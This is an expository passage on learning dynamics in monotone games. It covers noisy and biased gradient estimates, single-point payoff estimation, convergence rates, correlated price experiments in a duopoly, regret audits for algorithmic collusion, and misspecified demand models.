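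The requirement that the squared steps have a finite sum rules out steps of 1/√t or larger. Mertikopoulos and Zhou remark that players can take larger steps if extreme errors are rare enough. Steps of t^(−β) suffice when the noise has a finite moment of some order above 2/β − 2. For example, steps of t^(−1/4) require a finite moment of order above six, which normally distributed noise has.

Bravo and colleagues make the same two assumptions about gradient feedback, in the form E[ĝ_t | past] = v(x_t) and E[|ĝ_t|² | past] ≤ V² for some finite V. Their games have compact convex action sets and Lipschitz gradients and satisfy Rosen's condition, which they call monotonicity. For strongly monotone games with step sizes c/t, they also show that the expected squared distance to equilibrium falls like 1/t if c is larger than 1/(2μ). In the duopoly, 1/(2μ) is 1/3.

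A smaller c can make convergence very slow. With c = 0.1, two sellers who start from the same price still have more than a fifth of their initial error after 10,000 rounds, even without noise. To choose c safely, players therefore need to know something about μ, which is a property of the whole game. Steps that shrink slightly more slowly than 1/t avoid this problem but give a slightly slower rate.

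The zero-mean assumption means that players follow the game's gradient v on average. If their estimates have bias b, they follow v + b instead, but the variational inequality that defines x* involves only v. Mertikopoulos and Zhou mention that a small bias would be admissible but exclude it for simplicity. Bravo and colleagues include bias because it is unavoidable in general when players see only payoffs.

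### Estimating a gradient from one payoff

A single decision-maker can easily estimate a slope by trying two nearby actions and comparing the payoffs. In a game, the other players may move between the two trials, so the difference in payoffs also reflects their changes. Bravo and colleagues point out this problem and instead use a method that needs only one payoff per round, which they trace to Spall (1997) and to Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2005).

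Each player i has a base action x_i and a small number δ. In each round the player

- draws a random direction z_i of length one,
- plays x_i + δz_i and receives a payoff û_i, and
- uses (d_i/δ) û_i z_i as the estimate of its payoff gradient, where d_i is the number of dimensions of its action.

For a price, z_i is simply +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the estimate is the profit divided by δ, with a plus sign after a price rise and a minus sign after a cut. No single estimate of this kind is any good, but their average is. Suppose both sellers have a base price of 2/3 and use δ = 0.1. Four outcomes are equally likely:

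| Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Seller 1's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.473 | 4.73 |
| 0.767 | 0.567 | 0.396 | 3.96 |
| 0.567 | 0.767 | 0.463 | −4.63 |
| 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.406 | −4.06 |

The average is exactly zero, which is the true gradient at the Nash price. The standard deviation is 4.4, although the true gradient always stays between −1 and 1.5. With δ = 0.01 the standard deviation would be about 44, because nearly the same profit is divided by a number ten times smaller. In general, the variance grows like 1/δ².

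### Why the perturbations must be independent

A first-order expansion with two players shows where the average comes from. If player 1 plays x_1 + δz_1 and player 2 plays x_2 + δz_2, then

u_1(x + δz) ≈ u_1(x) + δz_1 ∂u_1/∂x_1 + δz_2 ∂u_1/∂x_2.

Multiplying by z_1/δ gives player 1's estimate:

z_1 u_1(x)/δ + z_1² ∂u_1/∂x_1 + z_1z_2 ∂u_1/∂x_2.

The term z_1 u_1(x)/δ averages to zero because z_1 does, but it causes almost all the noise. The next term is the payoff gradient that player 1 wants, since z_1² = 1. The last term contains the derivative of player 1's payoff with respect to the rival's action, which is not part of player 1's payoff gradient. It averages to zero only if E[z_1z_2] = 0, which independent draws ensure. If the two sellers always moved their prices in the same direction, only the first and last rows of the table would occur, and the average estimate would be 0.33, with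 an error that does not shrink with δ.

The proof by Mertikopoulos and colleagues uses the independence of the players' perturbations to split the expectation of a product of two players' perturbations into a product of expectations, each of them zero. Bravo and colleagues state the independence requirement in a footnote. It is a condition on the players' joint behavior that no player can verify from its own payoffs, although it seems harmless when each player runs its own random number generator.

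### How large the bias is

The bias comes from the second- and higher-order terms that the expansion left out. Bravo and colleagues show that the estimate is unbiased for the gradient of a smoothed payoff, which is an average of u_i over nearby action profiles. If the payoff gradients are Lipschitz, the smoothed gradient differs from the true one by at most a constant times δ.

The bias can be of order δ. For example, suppose a single player's payoff is −x²/2 for positive x and 0 otherwise. This payoff is concave with a Lipschitz gradient, and its slope at 0 is zero. The gradient estimate at 0 is −δ/2 after a move up and 0 after a move down, so its average is −δ/4.

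Smoother payoffs give a smaller error. If third derivatives exist and stay bounded, the second-order terms cancel by symmetry and the bias for player 1 in a two-player game is approximately

(δ²/6) ∂³u_1/∂x_1³ + (δ²/2) ∂³u_1/∂x_1∂x_2².

Profit in the duopoly is quadratic in the two prices, so both derivatives are zero and single-point estimates are exactly unbiased away from the price limits.

Limits on actions are another source of bias. If prices must lie between 0 and 1, a seller whose base price is 1 cannot charge 1.1. Bravo and colleagues have each player first move the base action towards an interior point, by an amount proportional to δ, and then add the random change. With δ = 0.1, a seller moves its base price a fifth of the way towards 0.5 and then adds or subtracts 0.1. From a base price of 1 it charges 0.8 or 1, both of which are allowed. From 2/3, however, it experiments around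 0.633, where the gradient is 0.05 instead of 0. This bias is of order δ even though the payoffs are quadratic.

This error matters less than it seems, since it comes from treating the base price, rather than the price charged, as the action. If both sellers kept δ at 0.1 forever, their recorded base prices would drift to 0.708, but the prices they charged would average 2/3.

### Balancing the two errors

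A small δ makes the bias small and the noise large, and a large δ does the opposite. Bravo and colleagues prove that the actions played converge to the Nash equilibrium with probability one, in games that satisfy Rosen's condition, if η_t and δ_t both tend to zero and

Σ η_t = ∞, Σ η_t δ_t < ∞ and Σ η_t²/δ_t² < ∞.

These are the conditions of the distance argument with B_t proportional to δ_t and M_t proportional to 1/δ_t. For η_t = t^(−p) and δ_t = t^(−q), with p at most 1, they become p + q > 1 and p − q > 1/2. Adding the two inequalities gives p > 3/4. For example, η_t = t^(−0.9) with δ_t = t^(−0.3) satisfies both. Step sizes of 1/√t, the usual choice for low regret, violate the conditions for any choice of δ_t.

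Mertikopoulos and colleagues analyze the errors of other methods in the same way, including some errors that don't come from measurement. The trial points of extragradient and optimistic gradient lie about one step from the base action. This offset counts as a bias of order η_t, which passes the test whenever the squared step sizes have a finite sum. The table lists the order of magnitude of each error, with noise given as a standard deviation.

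| Method | What the player sees | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | own gradient plus zero-mean noise | none | constant |
| Multiplicative weights | payoff of each own action against the rivals' draws | none | constant |
| Extragradient, optimistic gradient | noisy own gradient at a trial point | η_t | constant |
| Dampened gradient approximation | own payoff before and after a joint perturbation | 1/t | constant |
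| Single-point estimation | own payoff | δ_t | 1/δ_t |
| EXP3 | payoff of the action drawn | δ_t | 1/δ_t |

Dampened gradient approximation is the method of Bervoets and colleagues for actions that are nonnegative numbers. In round t, each player plays its base action, then plays an action 1/t above or below it, chosen at random. The player raises the base action in proportion to the change in payoff if the move was upward, and lowers it in that proportion if the move was downward. The noise stays constant because the method uses the change in payoff, which is of order 1/t.

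EXP3 applies multiplicative weights to finite games in which a player learns only the payoff of the action it drew. The player divides that payoff by the probability of the draw, so that rarely used actions count for more when they occur, and sets the estimates for all other actions to zero. To keep the probabilities from becoming too small, it picks an action uniformly at random with probability δ_t. This mixing limits the noise in the estimates but also biases them.

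The conditions are much weaker when the players' incentives near the solution are strict. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, defection earns more than cooperation by at least a fixed margin, whatever the other player does. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that noisy gradient ascent, multiplicative weights and EXP3 then eliminate the dominated action with probability one, even with a constant step size, and that the bias only has to tend to zero. This happens because the player's running total in favour of defection grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the accumulated noise grows more slowly. Interior equilibria such as the Nash price have no such margin, because the gradient there is zero.

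### From n^(−1/3) to n^(−1/2)

How fast play converges in strongly monotone games depends on how carefully the proof treats the bias. Let E_t be the expected squared distance between the base actions and x*. Strong monotonicity turns the distance argument into

E_t+1 ≤ (1 − 2μη_t) E_t + 2η_t D B δ_t + η_t² V²/δ_t²,

where Bδ_t now limits the bias and V²/δ_t² the mean square of the estimate. With η_t proportional to 1/t, the bias adds an error of order δ_t and the noise an error of order η_t/δ_t². The two are equal if δ_t is proportional to t^(−1/3), and E_t is then of order t^(−1/3). This is the rate that Bravo and colleagues proved in 2018. They add that step sizes which shrink like t^(−p) with p below 1 give the same rate, but their own recursion gives t^(−p/3), which is slower.

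They noted that the best rate for a single decision-maker with a smooth, strongly concave payoff was n^(−1/2) after n rounds, and left open whether the same rate is possible in games. Bringing the expected squared distance down to 0.01 takes roughly a million rounds at the n^(−1/3) rate and roughly ten thousand at the n^(−1/2) rate, if the constants are similar.

Drusvyatskiy, Fazel and Ratliff, in *Improved Rates for Derivative Free Gradient Play in Strongly Monotone Games* (2022), showed that games are no harder than single-player optimization. They kept essentially the same method but improved the analysis by treating the gradient estimates as unbiased estimates for a slightly different game with smoothed payoffs. The equilibrium of that game lies within a distance of order δ of x*, so the bias contributes a term of order δ² to the squared distance from x*, rather than one of order δ.

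The same improvement follows from the recursion above. It charged the bias at the full diameter D, as if play were always as far from x* as possible, although play near x* can lose only a little from a wrong gradient. Since 2|b||x − x*| is at most μ|x − x*|² + |b|²/μ,

E_t+1 ≤ (1 − μη_t) E_t + η_t B²δ_t²/μ + η_t² V²/δ_t².

The errors to balance are now δ_t² and η_t/δ_t². They are of the same order when δ_t is proportional to t^(−1/4), which makes E_t of order t^(−1/2). The only change for the players is that they should use somewhat larger perturbations, since t^(−1/4) falls more slowly than t^(−1/3).

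Ba, Lin, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback*, reach the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, by replacing the pull towards an interior point with a barrier, a function that rises to infinity at the edge of the action set. The curvature of the barrier determines how far a player may move from its current action when experimenting. For prices between 0 and 1, the barrier −log p − log(1 − p) allows changes of up to about 0.30 from a price of 2/3 and about 0.05 from a price of 0.95, so the seller never leaves the allowed range. Their method also keeps a single player's regret at order √T, up to logarithmic factors, when that player's payoffs are smooth and strongly concave and the opponents behave arbitrarily. Bravo and colleagues' theorems cover only the case in which every player uses the method.

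Shamir (2013) proved that n^(−1/2) is the best possible rate for one decision-maker who sees noisy payoffs, so no method can improve on it for games in general. The duopoly shows that the limit comes from experimenting and noise, not from bias. The bias there can be zero, and the base prices would converge faster if the sellers kept δ large, but the prices they charge differ from the base prices by δ_t. The squared distance of the charged prices from equilibrium therefore contains a term of order δ_t² from experimenting and one of order η_t/δ_t² from noise. The product of these terms is of order η_t, so with steps of order 1/t their sum cannot fall faster than 1/√t.

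For the two sellers, η_t = 1/(3t) and δ_t = 0.4t^(−1/4) are reasonable choices. By a rough calculation, the root-mean-square distance of the charged prices from 2/3 is about 0.06 after 10,000 rounds and about 0.02 after a million. With exact gradients and a constant step of 0.1, the sellers were within 0.007 after 25 rounds. Experimenting also costs each seller δ_t² of profit per round, or about 32 over the 10,000 rounds. That is small compared with a total Nash profit of about 4,444, but it grows like √T, so experimenting alone produces regret of the same order as the unavoidable worst-case regret.

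### Using more than one payoff

Most of the noise in a single-point estimate comes from the level of the payoff, which carries no information about its slope. A player can subtract any number that it fixes before drawing z_i without changing the average of the estimate. If seller 1 subtracts 4/9, its profit at the Nash price, the four estimates in the table become 0.28, −0.48, −0.18 and 0.38. Their standard deviation falls from 4.4 to 0.35 and no longer grows without bound as δ shrinks. The remaining noise comes from the rival's price changes. However, if the profit a seller observes also contains random noise with standard deviation σ, subtracting a constant leaves noise of σ/δ in the estimate.

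Subtracting the payoffs at mirrored actions cancels their common level. In *Efficient Distributed Learning in Stochastic Non-cooperative Games without Information Exchange* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2022), the players draw perturbations z, play x + δz and then x − δz, and divide the difference in payoffs by 2δ. They repeat this for ℓ independent draws of z before anyone changes a base action. If the payoffs have continuous third derivatives, the bias is of order δ² and the variance is of order 1/(ℓδ²). A single-point estimate with z drawn the same way has the same expected value, because the distribution of z is symmetric. The smaller bias therefore comes from the smoother payoffs, and mirroring reduces only the noise.

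The players do not need to exchange messages, but they must all play the mirrored action in the same round and keep the base action fixed for the same 2ℓ rounds. A rival who updated early would change the payoff between the two halves of a pair. Bravo and colleagues use a single payoff because of this difficulty.

Li and colleagues report a rate between n^(−1/2) and n^(−1) in strongly monotone games, faster than the n^(−1/3) rate from 2018. Their n counts periods, each containing ℓ pairs of plays. Suppose that ℓ grows like n^a, with a between 0 and 1. Balancing a bias term of order δ² against a noise term of order 1/(nℓδ²) gives an error of n^(−(1+a)/2), which covers the range they report. But n periods then contain about N = n^(1+a) plays, so the error is N^(−1/2) whatever a is. Measured in plays, larger batches do not speed up learning under this balance. The rate also applies only to the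 base actions, so it leaves out the distance between them and the actions the players try out.

A second payoff observation helps more in games with shared constraints of the kind that Rosen allowed. *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* (Tatarenko and Kamgarpour, 2025) studies linear constraints of this kind, such as a cap on total output. Players see their own costs and how far the constraints are from binding. The method adds a fictitious player who sets a price for violating each constraint. The original players' payoff gradients are strongly monotone, but those of the enlarged game are not, so the method also gives the fictitious player's payoff a concave term that shrinks over time. The actions converge to Rosen's normalised equilibrium with equal weights.

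With one payoff per round, the rate is slightly slower than t^(−1/4). If the players observe a second payoff in each round, the variance of their estimates stays bounded, and the rate improves to slightly slower than t^(−1/2). When the equilibrium lies in the interior of the action sets, the exponents rise to nearly 4/15 with one payoff and to 4/7 with two.

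## What happens when the bias does not vanish

The convergence theorems for noisy gradients assume that the bias shrinks to zero. Sellers in the duopoly who experiment independently meet this condition because their single-point estimates are unbiased away from the price limits. If their experiments are correlated, the estimates have a bias that does not shrink as the experiments get smaller.

### Experiments that move together

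Suppose each seller still raises or lowers its price by δ with equal probability, but the two random signs now have correlation ρ, so that E[z_1z_2] = ρ. The term in seller 1's estimate that contains the rival's price no longer averages to zero, and the average estimate is

v_1 + ρ ∂u_1/∂p_2 = 1 − 2p_1 + 0.5p_2 + 0.5ρp_1.

This is the seller's payoff gradient plus ρ times the effect of the rival's price on the seller's profit. Because profit is quadratic, the formula is exact for every δ.

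Prices settle where both sellers' average estimates are zero, which happens at a common price of

p = 1/(1.5 − 0.5ρ).

The price is 0.5 for ρ = −1, 2/3 for ρ = 0, 0.8 for ρ = 0.5 and 1 for ρ = 1. When ρ = 1, each seller only sees what happens when both prices rise or fall together. It therefore estimates the slope of p(1 − 0.5p), the profit of a seller whose rival always matches its price, and this profit peaks at the monopoly price. When ρ = −1, the rival cuts its price whenever the seller raises its own, so price rises look worse than they are and both sellers end up below the Nash price.

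Sellers' price experiments can be correlated without anyone intending it. Two sellers may run the same software with the same random numbers, or both try higher prices at weekends. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models bid in simulated auctions and measured the correlation between their bids after accounting for the features of each order. Two deployments of the same model under different prompts had a correlation of 0.053, while different models had almost none. A correlation of 0.053 between the sellers' experiments would raise the limit price only from 0.667 to 0.679.

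Either seller can remove the bias from both estimates by drawing its own signs independently, which makes E[z_1z_2] zero. Starting from 1, both prices would then drift down to 2/3, and each seller, including the one that corrected the error, would earn 0.444 per round in the long run instead of 0.5.

### The equilibrium of a different game

More generally, suppose the average estimate at profile x is v(x) + b(x), where b is a continuous function of the current actions. Players with small steps follow v + b, so play can only come to rest at a point x̂ where

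⟨v(x̂) + b(x̂), x − x̂⟩ ≤ 0 for every allowed x.

This is the variational inequality for Nash equilibrium with v + b in place of v. If each player chooses one number, x̂ satisfies the first-order conditions for equilibrium in a game whose payoffs have v + b as their gradients. With correlated experiments, seller i behaves as if its profit were

p_i(1 − (1 − 0.25ρ)p_i + 0.5p_j).

For ρ = 1, the seller acts as though a price rise of 0.1 reduces its sales by 0.075 units, when the true reduction is 0.1. Sellers who fit a demand curve without the rival's price can make the same kind of mistake.

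If v + b satisfies Rosen's condition, the convergence theorems apply to it, and play converges with probability one to the equilibrium of v + b instead of that of v. The biased duopoly satisfies the condition for every ρ because the Jacobian of v + b has eigenvalues −1.5 + 0.5ρ and −2.5 + 0.5ρ. More data and smaller steps therefore only bring the sellers closer to 1/(1.5 − 0.5ρ).

### How far a lasting bias can move play

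In a strongly monotone game, the biased rest point lies within |b(x̂)|/μ of the Nash equilibrium x*. To prove this, take the inequality for x̂ with x = x* and the one for x* with x = x̂, and add them:

⟨v(x̂) − v(x*), x* − x̂⟩ + ⟨b(x̂), x* − x̂⟩ ≤ 0.

Strong monotonicity makes the first term at least μ|x̂ − x*|². The second is at least −|b(x̂)||x̂ − x*|. Dividing by the distance gives

|x̂ − x*| ≤ |b(x̂)|/μ.

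The duopoly with ρ = 1 attains this bound. At prices of 1 each seller's bias is 0.5, so the bias vector has length 0.707, and dividing by μ = 1.5 gives 0.471. The distance from (1, 1) to (2/3, 2/3) is also 0.471. The bound is tight because the bias pushes both prices the same way, the direction in which the gradients change most slowly. Biases of 0.5 for one seller and −0.5 for the other give a vector of the same length but move the prices only to 0.867 and 0.467, a distance of 0.283 from (2/3, 2/3).

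Ho, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design*, prove a related bound that needs the bias only at the true equilibrium. They add a small multiple δ of one common function f to every bidder's cost, on purpose, to learn how the bidders' equilibrium responds. Their proof shows that the equilibrium moves by at most

δ|∇f(x*)|/(μ − δC),

where C limits how fast the gradient of f can change. For the sellers with ρ = 1, the bias at the Nash price is 1/3 each and its slope is 0.5, so the bound is 0.471/(1.5 − 0.5), which is exact again.

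Both bounds concern the rest point. Errors that depend on the history of play may leave no rest point at all, but play still ends up near x*. Ho and colleagues show that if every gradient is wrong by at most B, then

|x_t+1 − x*| ≤ √γ |x_t − x*| + ηB, with γ = 1 − 2ημ + η²ℓ².

The distance therefore shrinks geometrically until it is about ηB/(1 − √γ), which tends to B/μ as η becomes small. In the duopoly, this final distance is 0.79B with η = 0.1, compared with 0.67B for very small steps. Their lemma also covers errors in the projection onto the allowed set. Such an error does not shrink with the step size, so with η = 0.1 the resulting distance may be nearly eight times the error, and smaller steps increase this multiple.

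Noise and bias together are the subject of Hossain, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Strategically Acquire Resources in Competition*. Their players are traders who buy the same asset and push up its price. Each trader sees the prices, estimates two coefficients for how strongly trades move them, and works out from these how much the others must have traded. Errors in the coefficients bias the trader's gradient. If the bias of each player is at most Δ, the expected squared distance to equilibrium after R rounds is of order

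log³R/R + Δ log²R,

ignoring constants and the number of players. The second term grows with R, which looks alarming, but the growth seems to come mostly from the proof. It charges the bias at the full diameter of the action sets in every round, like the first analysis of single-point estimates. With a common schedule of steps that shrink to zero, the sharper recursion from the later analysis shows that the noise dies out and the expected squared distance ends up no larger than about B²/μ², where B now bounds the length of the whole bias vector. So the noise does not make a lasting bias any worse in the long run. Hossain and colleagues' method does not need to know μ and lets players use different step sizes, which this short argument does not cover.

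### Merely monotone games

Without strong monotonicity, a tiny bias can move play a long way. Let one player receive εxy and the other −εxy, where ε is a small positive number. With a constant bias (b_1, b_2), the gradients are zero at

x = b_2/ε, y = −b_1/ε,

which is a distance |b|/ε from the equilibrium at the origin. For any fixed bias, this distance is as large as one likes if ε is small enough. If the actions must lie between −1 and 1, a bias larger than ε in each gradient outweighs anything the other player can do. With ε = 0.01 and a bias of 0.02 for both players, both move to 1 and stay there.

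In the game where both players receive −½(x_1 + x_2)², a bias of 0.01 for one player and −0.01 for the other leaves the sum of the actions at zero while the difference grows without bound. With actions between −1 and 1, play stops at (1, −1). This is also an equilibrium, but play reaches it because of the bias.

The bias affects players' incentives to deviate much less than it affects their distance from equilibrium. In any concave game, player i's gain from deviating from x̂ is at most the gain under the tangent to its payoff at x̂, which the inequality for x̂ limits to |b_i|D_i, where D_i is the width of player i's action set. In the bilinear game with ε = 0.01, the second player at (1, 1) could gain 0.02 by moving to −1, and the first could gain nothing. Whether a biased outcome is close to Nash in a merely monotone game therefore depends on whether closeness is measured by actions or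 by incentives to deviate.

### Bias that grows with the action

A bias can also be zero at the equilibrium and still drive play away from it. Suppose seller i's estimate has the bias 2(p_i − 2/3). Both sellers charging 2/3 is still a rest point. But if both prices are above 2/3 by the same small amount d, each seller's true gradient is −1.5d and the bias is 2d. The average estimate is then 0.5d, so prices rise until they reach 1. If both prices start the same small amount below 2/3, they fall to 0.

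The threshold follows from Ho and colleagues' lemma that adding δf to every cost lowers the strong monotonicity constant μ by at most δC. The biased game is therefore still strongly monotone if the slope of the bias is below μ, but this is not guaranteed if the slope is above μ.

Correlated experiments can cross this threshold if demand depends strongly on the rival's price. For demand a − bp_i + cp_j, the limit price is a/(2b − c − ρc), and the common price is stable only if (1 + ρ)c < 2b. Take a = b = 1 and c = 1.2. The game is strongly monotone with a Nash price of 1.25, but if ρ exceeds 2/3, prices rise until something stops them. This demand function is unusual because an equal rise in both prices increases both sellers' sales. If c < b, as in most models of substitutes, no correlation can destabilise prices.

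Merely monotone games need not pull play toward equilibrium, so even a small bias can keep play away from it. Suppose the first player's gradient in the game xy has the bias 0.1(x − x³) and play moves in continuous time. The bias pushes play outward near the equilibrium at the origin and inward far from it, so play settles into a cycle about 1.15 from the equilibrium. The bias never exceeds 0.04 along this cycle. Replacing 0.1 with 0.01 makes the bias ten times smaller but leaves the cycle at about the same distance. Extragradient and optimistic steps pull play inward in proportion to their step size, so they do not help if the steps are small compared with the bias. Mertikopoulos and colleagues recall that slight changes to such games can trap all these methods in cycles that contain no equilibrium.

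### What a biased learner gives up

The regret bound for online gradient ascent applies to regret measured with the estimated gradients. If the estimates are biased by at most B_i, the true linearised regret can be larger by B_iD_i in every round, so average regret need not vanish as T grows. At the monopoly price with ρ = 1, each seller's linearised regret is 0.5 per round, exactly B_iD_i. Hossain and colleagues state, omitting the proof, that their method is "approximately no-regret" against arbitrary opponents. With a lasting bias, the approximation error is a constant per-round term like B_iD_i.

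True regret is much smaller when the payoff is strongly concave in the player's own action. In the duopoly, a seller's true gradient at an interior rest point is −b_i, and the seller would gain b_i²/4 by moving to its best response.

| Correlation ρ | Limit price | Profit per round | Best response | Profit forgone per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.016 |
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.667 | 0 |
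| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.7 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.0625 |

At a price of 1, each seller forgoes 0.0625 per round, or 625 over 10,000 rounds. An unbiased gradient learner's regret over the same number of rounds would be at most 150. The sellers are no longer no-regret learners, so the theorem that rules out high prices in this game does not apply. Both still earn more than they would at the Nash price.

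### Auditing regret

High prices in the duopoly show up in the sellers' regret, so a regulator could audit that regret. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose such an audit in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*. It tests a seller's calibrated regret, which is the most the seller could have gained by using a fixed rule to replace each price it charged with another. They call low calibrated regret "plausible non-collusion". The audit examines one seller at a time and doesn't require its source code or evidence of an agreement.

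The auditor has to estimate what the seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. Hartline and colleagues have the seller's algorithm draw each price at random and log the probabilities. For each price the algorithm might have charged, the auditor divides the observed sales by that price's probability if it was drawn and counts zero if it was not, which gives an unbiased estimate of sales at that price. The first version required every price to have some chance of being drawn. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement and assumes the worst demand consistent with the data at prices the seller never tried.

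Ordinary regret would be too weak a test. In an example from the 2024 paper, two sellers have competitive prices of about 0.50 and 0.55. The second charges 0.66. The first can tell when a buyer values both goods at 0.5 or less, and it charges those buyers 0.3 and the rest 0.66. No single price would have earned the first seller more, so its ordinary regret is not positive, but it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66. The 2025 paper gives an example without private information. One seller uses an algorithm that mostly charges the price with the best record so far, and the other manipulates that algorithm. Both sellers' ordinary regret vanishes, yet they charge high prices in a constant fraction of rounds and both earn more than in any correlated equilibrium. This cannot happen in the duopoly, because its only coarse correlated equilibrium is the Nash price.

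An audit with accurate estimates and known costs would catch the two sellers who ended up at 1 through correlated experiments, even though their mistake was honest. Hartline and colleagues consider a failure to optimise that is visible in the data enough to fail an algorithm, because sellers can choose algorithms that avoid it whatever their rivals do.

The audit can miss biased sellers if the regulator does not know their costs, because it passes any seller whose regret is low for some cost within a plausible range. In the duopoly, a cost of c per unit adds c to a seller's payoff gradient, so a constant upward bias of c is indistinguishable from a cost. Sellers who charge 1 look perfectly competitive if their costs could be 0.5, as do sellers who charge 0.8 if their costs could be 0.2. The 2025 paper demonstrates this with simulations in which Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm,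 reached high prices. Estimated regret was high when the auditor had a narrow range around the true cost and low when the range extended far above it. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* counts these cases as false negatives. Hartline and colleagues accept this limitation because regulators of human sellers already face it, and suggest that investigating which costs are reasonable could reduce it.

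The auditor must also tolerate some regret, because sellers incur it when they experiment. A seller at the Nash price who varies its price by 0.1 loses 0.01 in profit per round. An auditor who allows this much regret would also pass two sellers who always charge 0.8. A seller's low regret also gives the auditor no information about its rival. Baek and colleagues cite a result of Arunachaleswaran and others (2025) that prices rise above the competitive level when one seller uses a no-regret algorithm and the other optimises against it. In the duopoly, a seller who commits to 0.714 leads a no-regret rival to raise its price to 0.679. The committed seller earns 0.446, slightly more than at the Nash price, and its own regret is only 0.002 per round.

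Correlated experiments can mislead the auditor as well as the sellers. Suppose both sellers draw from the whole price range using the same random numbers, so that they charge the same price in every round. Sales logged at price p are then 1 − 0.5p, and the auditor would conclude that the best price is 1. The 2024 paper's model excludes this case because demand in a round may depend on a seller's past prices but not on its current draw. Real sellers that share software could violate this assumption without knowing it. The auditor could prevent the problem by supplying the random numbers.

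Xu and colleagues describe how bidders in first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, can coordinate without changing their individual behaviour. Each bid contains a random part that public information cannot explain, and members of a coalition make these random parts move together. Each member's bids still look like a competitive bidder's, so a test of one bidder's history flags the coalition no more often than it flags honest bidders. But the seller receives the highest bid, and coordination lowers it on average. For two bids drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected maximum is 2/3 if they are independent and 1/2 if they are identical.

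Regret does not separate the two cases reliably either. The coalition's members do have positive calibrated regret, but honest bidders with the same random variation have at least as much in all the settings Xu and colleagues simulated. They leave the general claim as a conjecture. The duopoly follows the same pattern. If both sellers vary their prices by δ around 2/3 with correlation ρ, each has a calibrated regret of

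δ²(1 − 0.25ρ)²,

which is 0.01 for independent variations of 0.1 and 0.0056 for identical ones. The closer the coordination, the better each seller looks.

Comparing bidders with each other would detect the coalition in principle, but Xu and colleagues found that ordinary pairs of bidders were already strongly correlated in 24 days of auctions for the right to build Ethereum blocks. A test that wrongly flags only 5% of pairs could not detect correlations below a threshold of 0.50 to 0.81, and a longer record would not lower that threshold.

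Banning all correlation would also prohibit some ordinary learning. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, ask whether learners with vanishing calibrated regret can avoid producing information that is useful to them. Players have such information when their joint play earns some of them more than any fixed action would, as in the alternation between (1, 1) and (−1, −1). They prove that for any such learner, and a broad class of opponents that adjust gradually, there are finite games in which play never comes close to an equilibrium without useful information. They conclude that recent laws in California and New York, which try to suppress implicit communication between pricing algorithms, conflict with learning. The theorem does not establish how common such games are among markets.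 In the duopoly, the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium, where a fixed price does as well as anything else, so sellers there can learn to compete without producing useful information.

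## Estimates computed from a wrong model of the payoffs

Many firms fit a model of demand to past data and use it to estimate their payoff gradient, rather than estimating the gradient directly from their profits. A wrong model usually gives a wrong gradient, and the error can persist even when the model's forecasts are exact, because the firms' own choices generate the data.

### A wrong slope that fits the data

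Two firms with no costs choose outputs q_1 and q_2, and the market price is P = 1 − q_1 − q_2. Firm i's profit is q_iP, so its payoff gradient is P − q_i. The game is strongly monotone, and at the Nash equilibrium each firm produces 1/3. Joint profit is highest when total output is 1/2, for example 1/4 each.

Suppose each firm believes that the price is A − s(q_1 + q_2). It never questions the slope s, but it refits the intercept A after every round so that the line passes through the latest price and total output. It then chooses the output that would maximise its profit if the line were right and the rival repeated its last output. Substituting the fitted intercept, A = P + s(q_1 + q_2), into this best response gives

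q_i,t+1 = q_i,t/2 + P_t/(2s).

Outputs stop changing when P = sq_i for both firms, which means that each produces 1/(2 + s).

| Believed slope s | Output per firm | Price | Fitted intercept A | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 (true) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 2 | 0.111 |

Two firms that believe the slope is 2 end up at the joint monopoly output. Each then forecasts a price of 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the price it sees in every round. The forecast is correct, but the gradient depends on the slope, which is wrong. Each firm thinks that raising its output by 0.1 would cut the price by 0.2, when the true fall is 0.1. Nothing it observes contradicts this, because it has stopped varying its output. Random shocks to the price would not reveal the error, since a line of any slope can pass through a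 single average price.

The firms in effect follow P − sq_i instead of P − q_i, so their gradient estimates have a lasting bias of (1 − s)q_i. With s = 2, the outputs' final distance from equilibrium is a third of the general bound |b|/μ.

Whether the firms reach the rest point depends on s. If both outputs are off from it by the same amount, each round multiplies the error by 1/2 − 1/s. With s = 2 the factor is zero, so firms that start at the Nash outputs move to 1/4 in a single round and stay there. With s = 0.5 the factor is −1.5, and the firms overshoot by more each round. Firms that fit A to the average of all past rounds react less and less to each new round, and their outputs converge for every positive s.

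*The Long Run Outcomes and Global Dynamics of a Duopoly Game* (Bischi, Chiarella and Kopel, 2004) studies firms that see the price but not the rival's output. Each firm believes that demand at every price is ε times the true demand, and infers the rival's output from the price. With ε = 1/s, linear demand and no costs, the equations reduce to the rule above, except that the firms now attribute the discrepancy to the rival's output instead of the intercept. When s = 2 and the price is 1/2, each firm infers that total output is 1/4. Since it produces 1/4 itself, it concludes that its rival produces nothing.

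Bischi and colleagues take this rule from Léonard and Nishimura (1999), who found that the rest point differs from Nash equilibrium and can be replaced by a two-round cycle as one firm's error grows. They add cost externalities, which make each firm's best response first rise and then fall with the rival's output. Mistaken beliefs about demand can then create extra rest points, even though the game has only one Nash equilibrium when firms know the demand. Where play ends up depends on where it starts, and welfare is lower at the extra rest points than at the Nash equilibrium.

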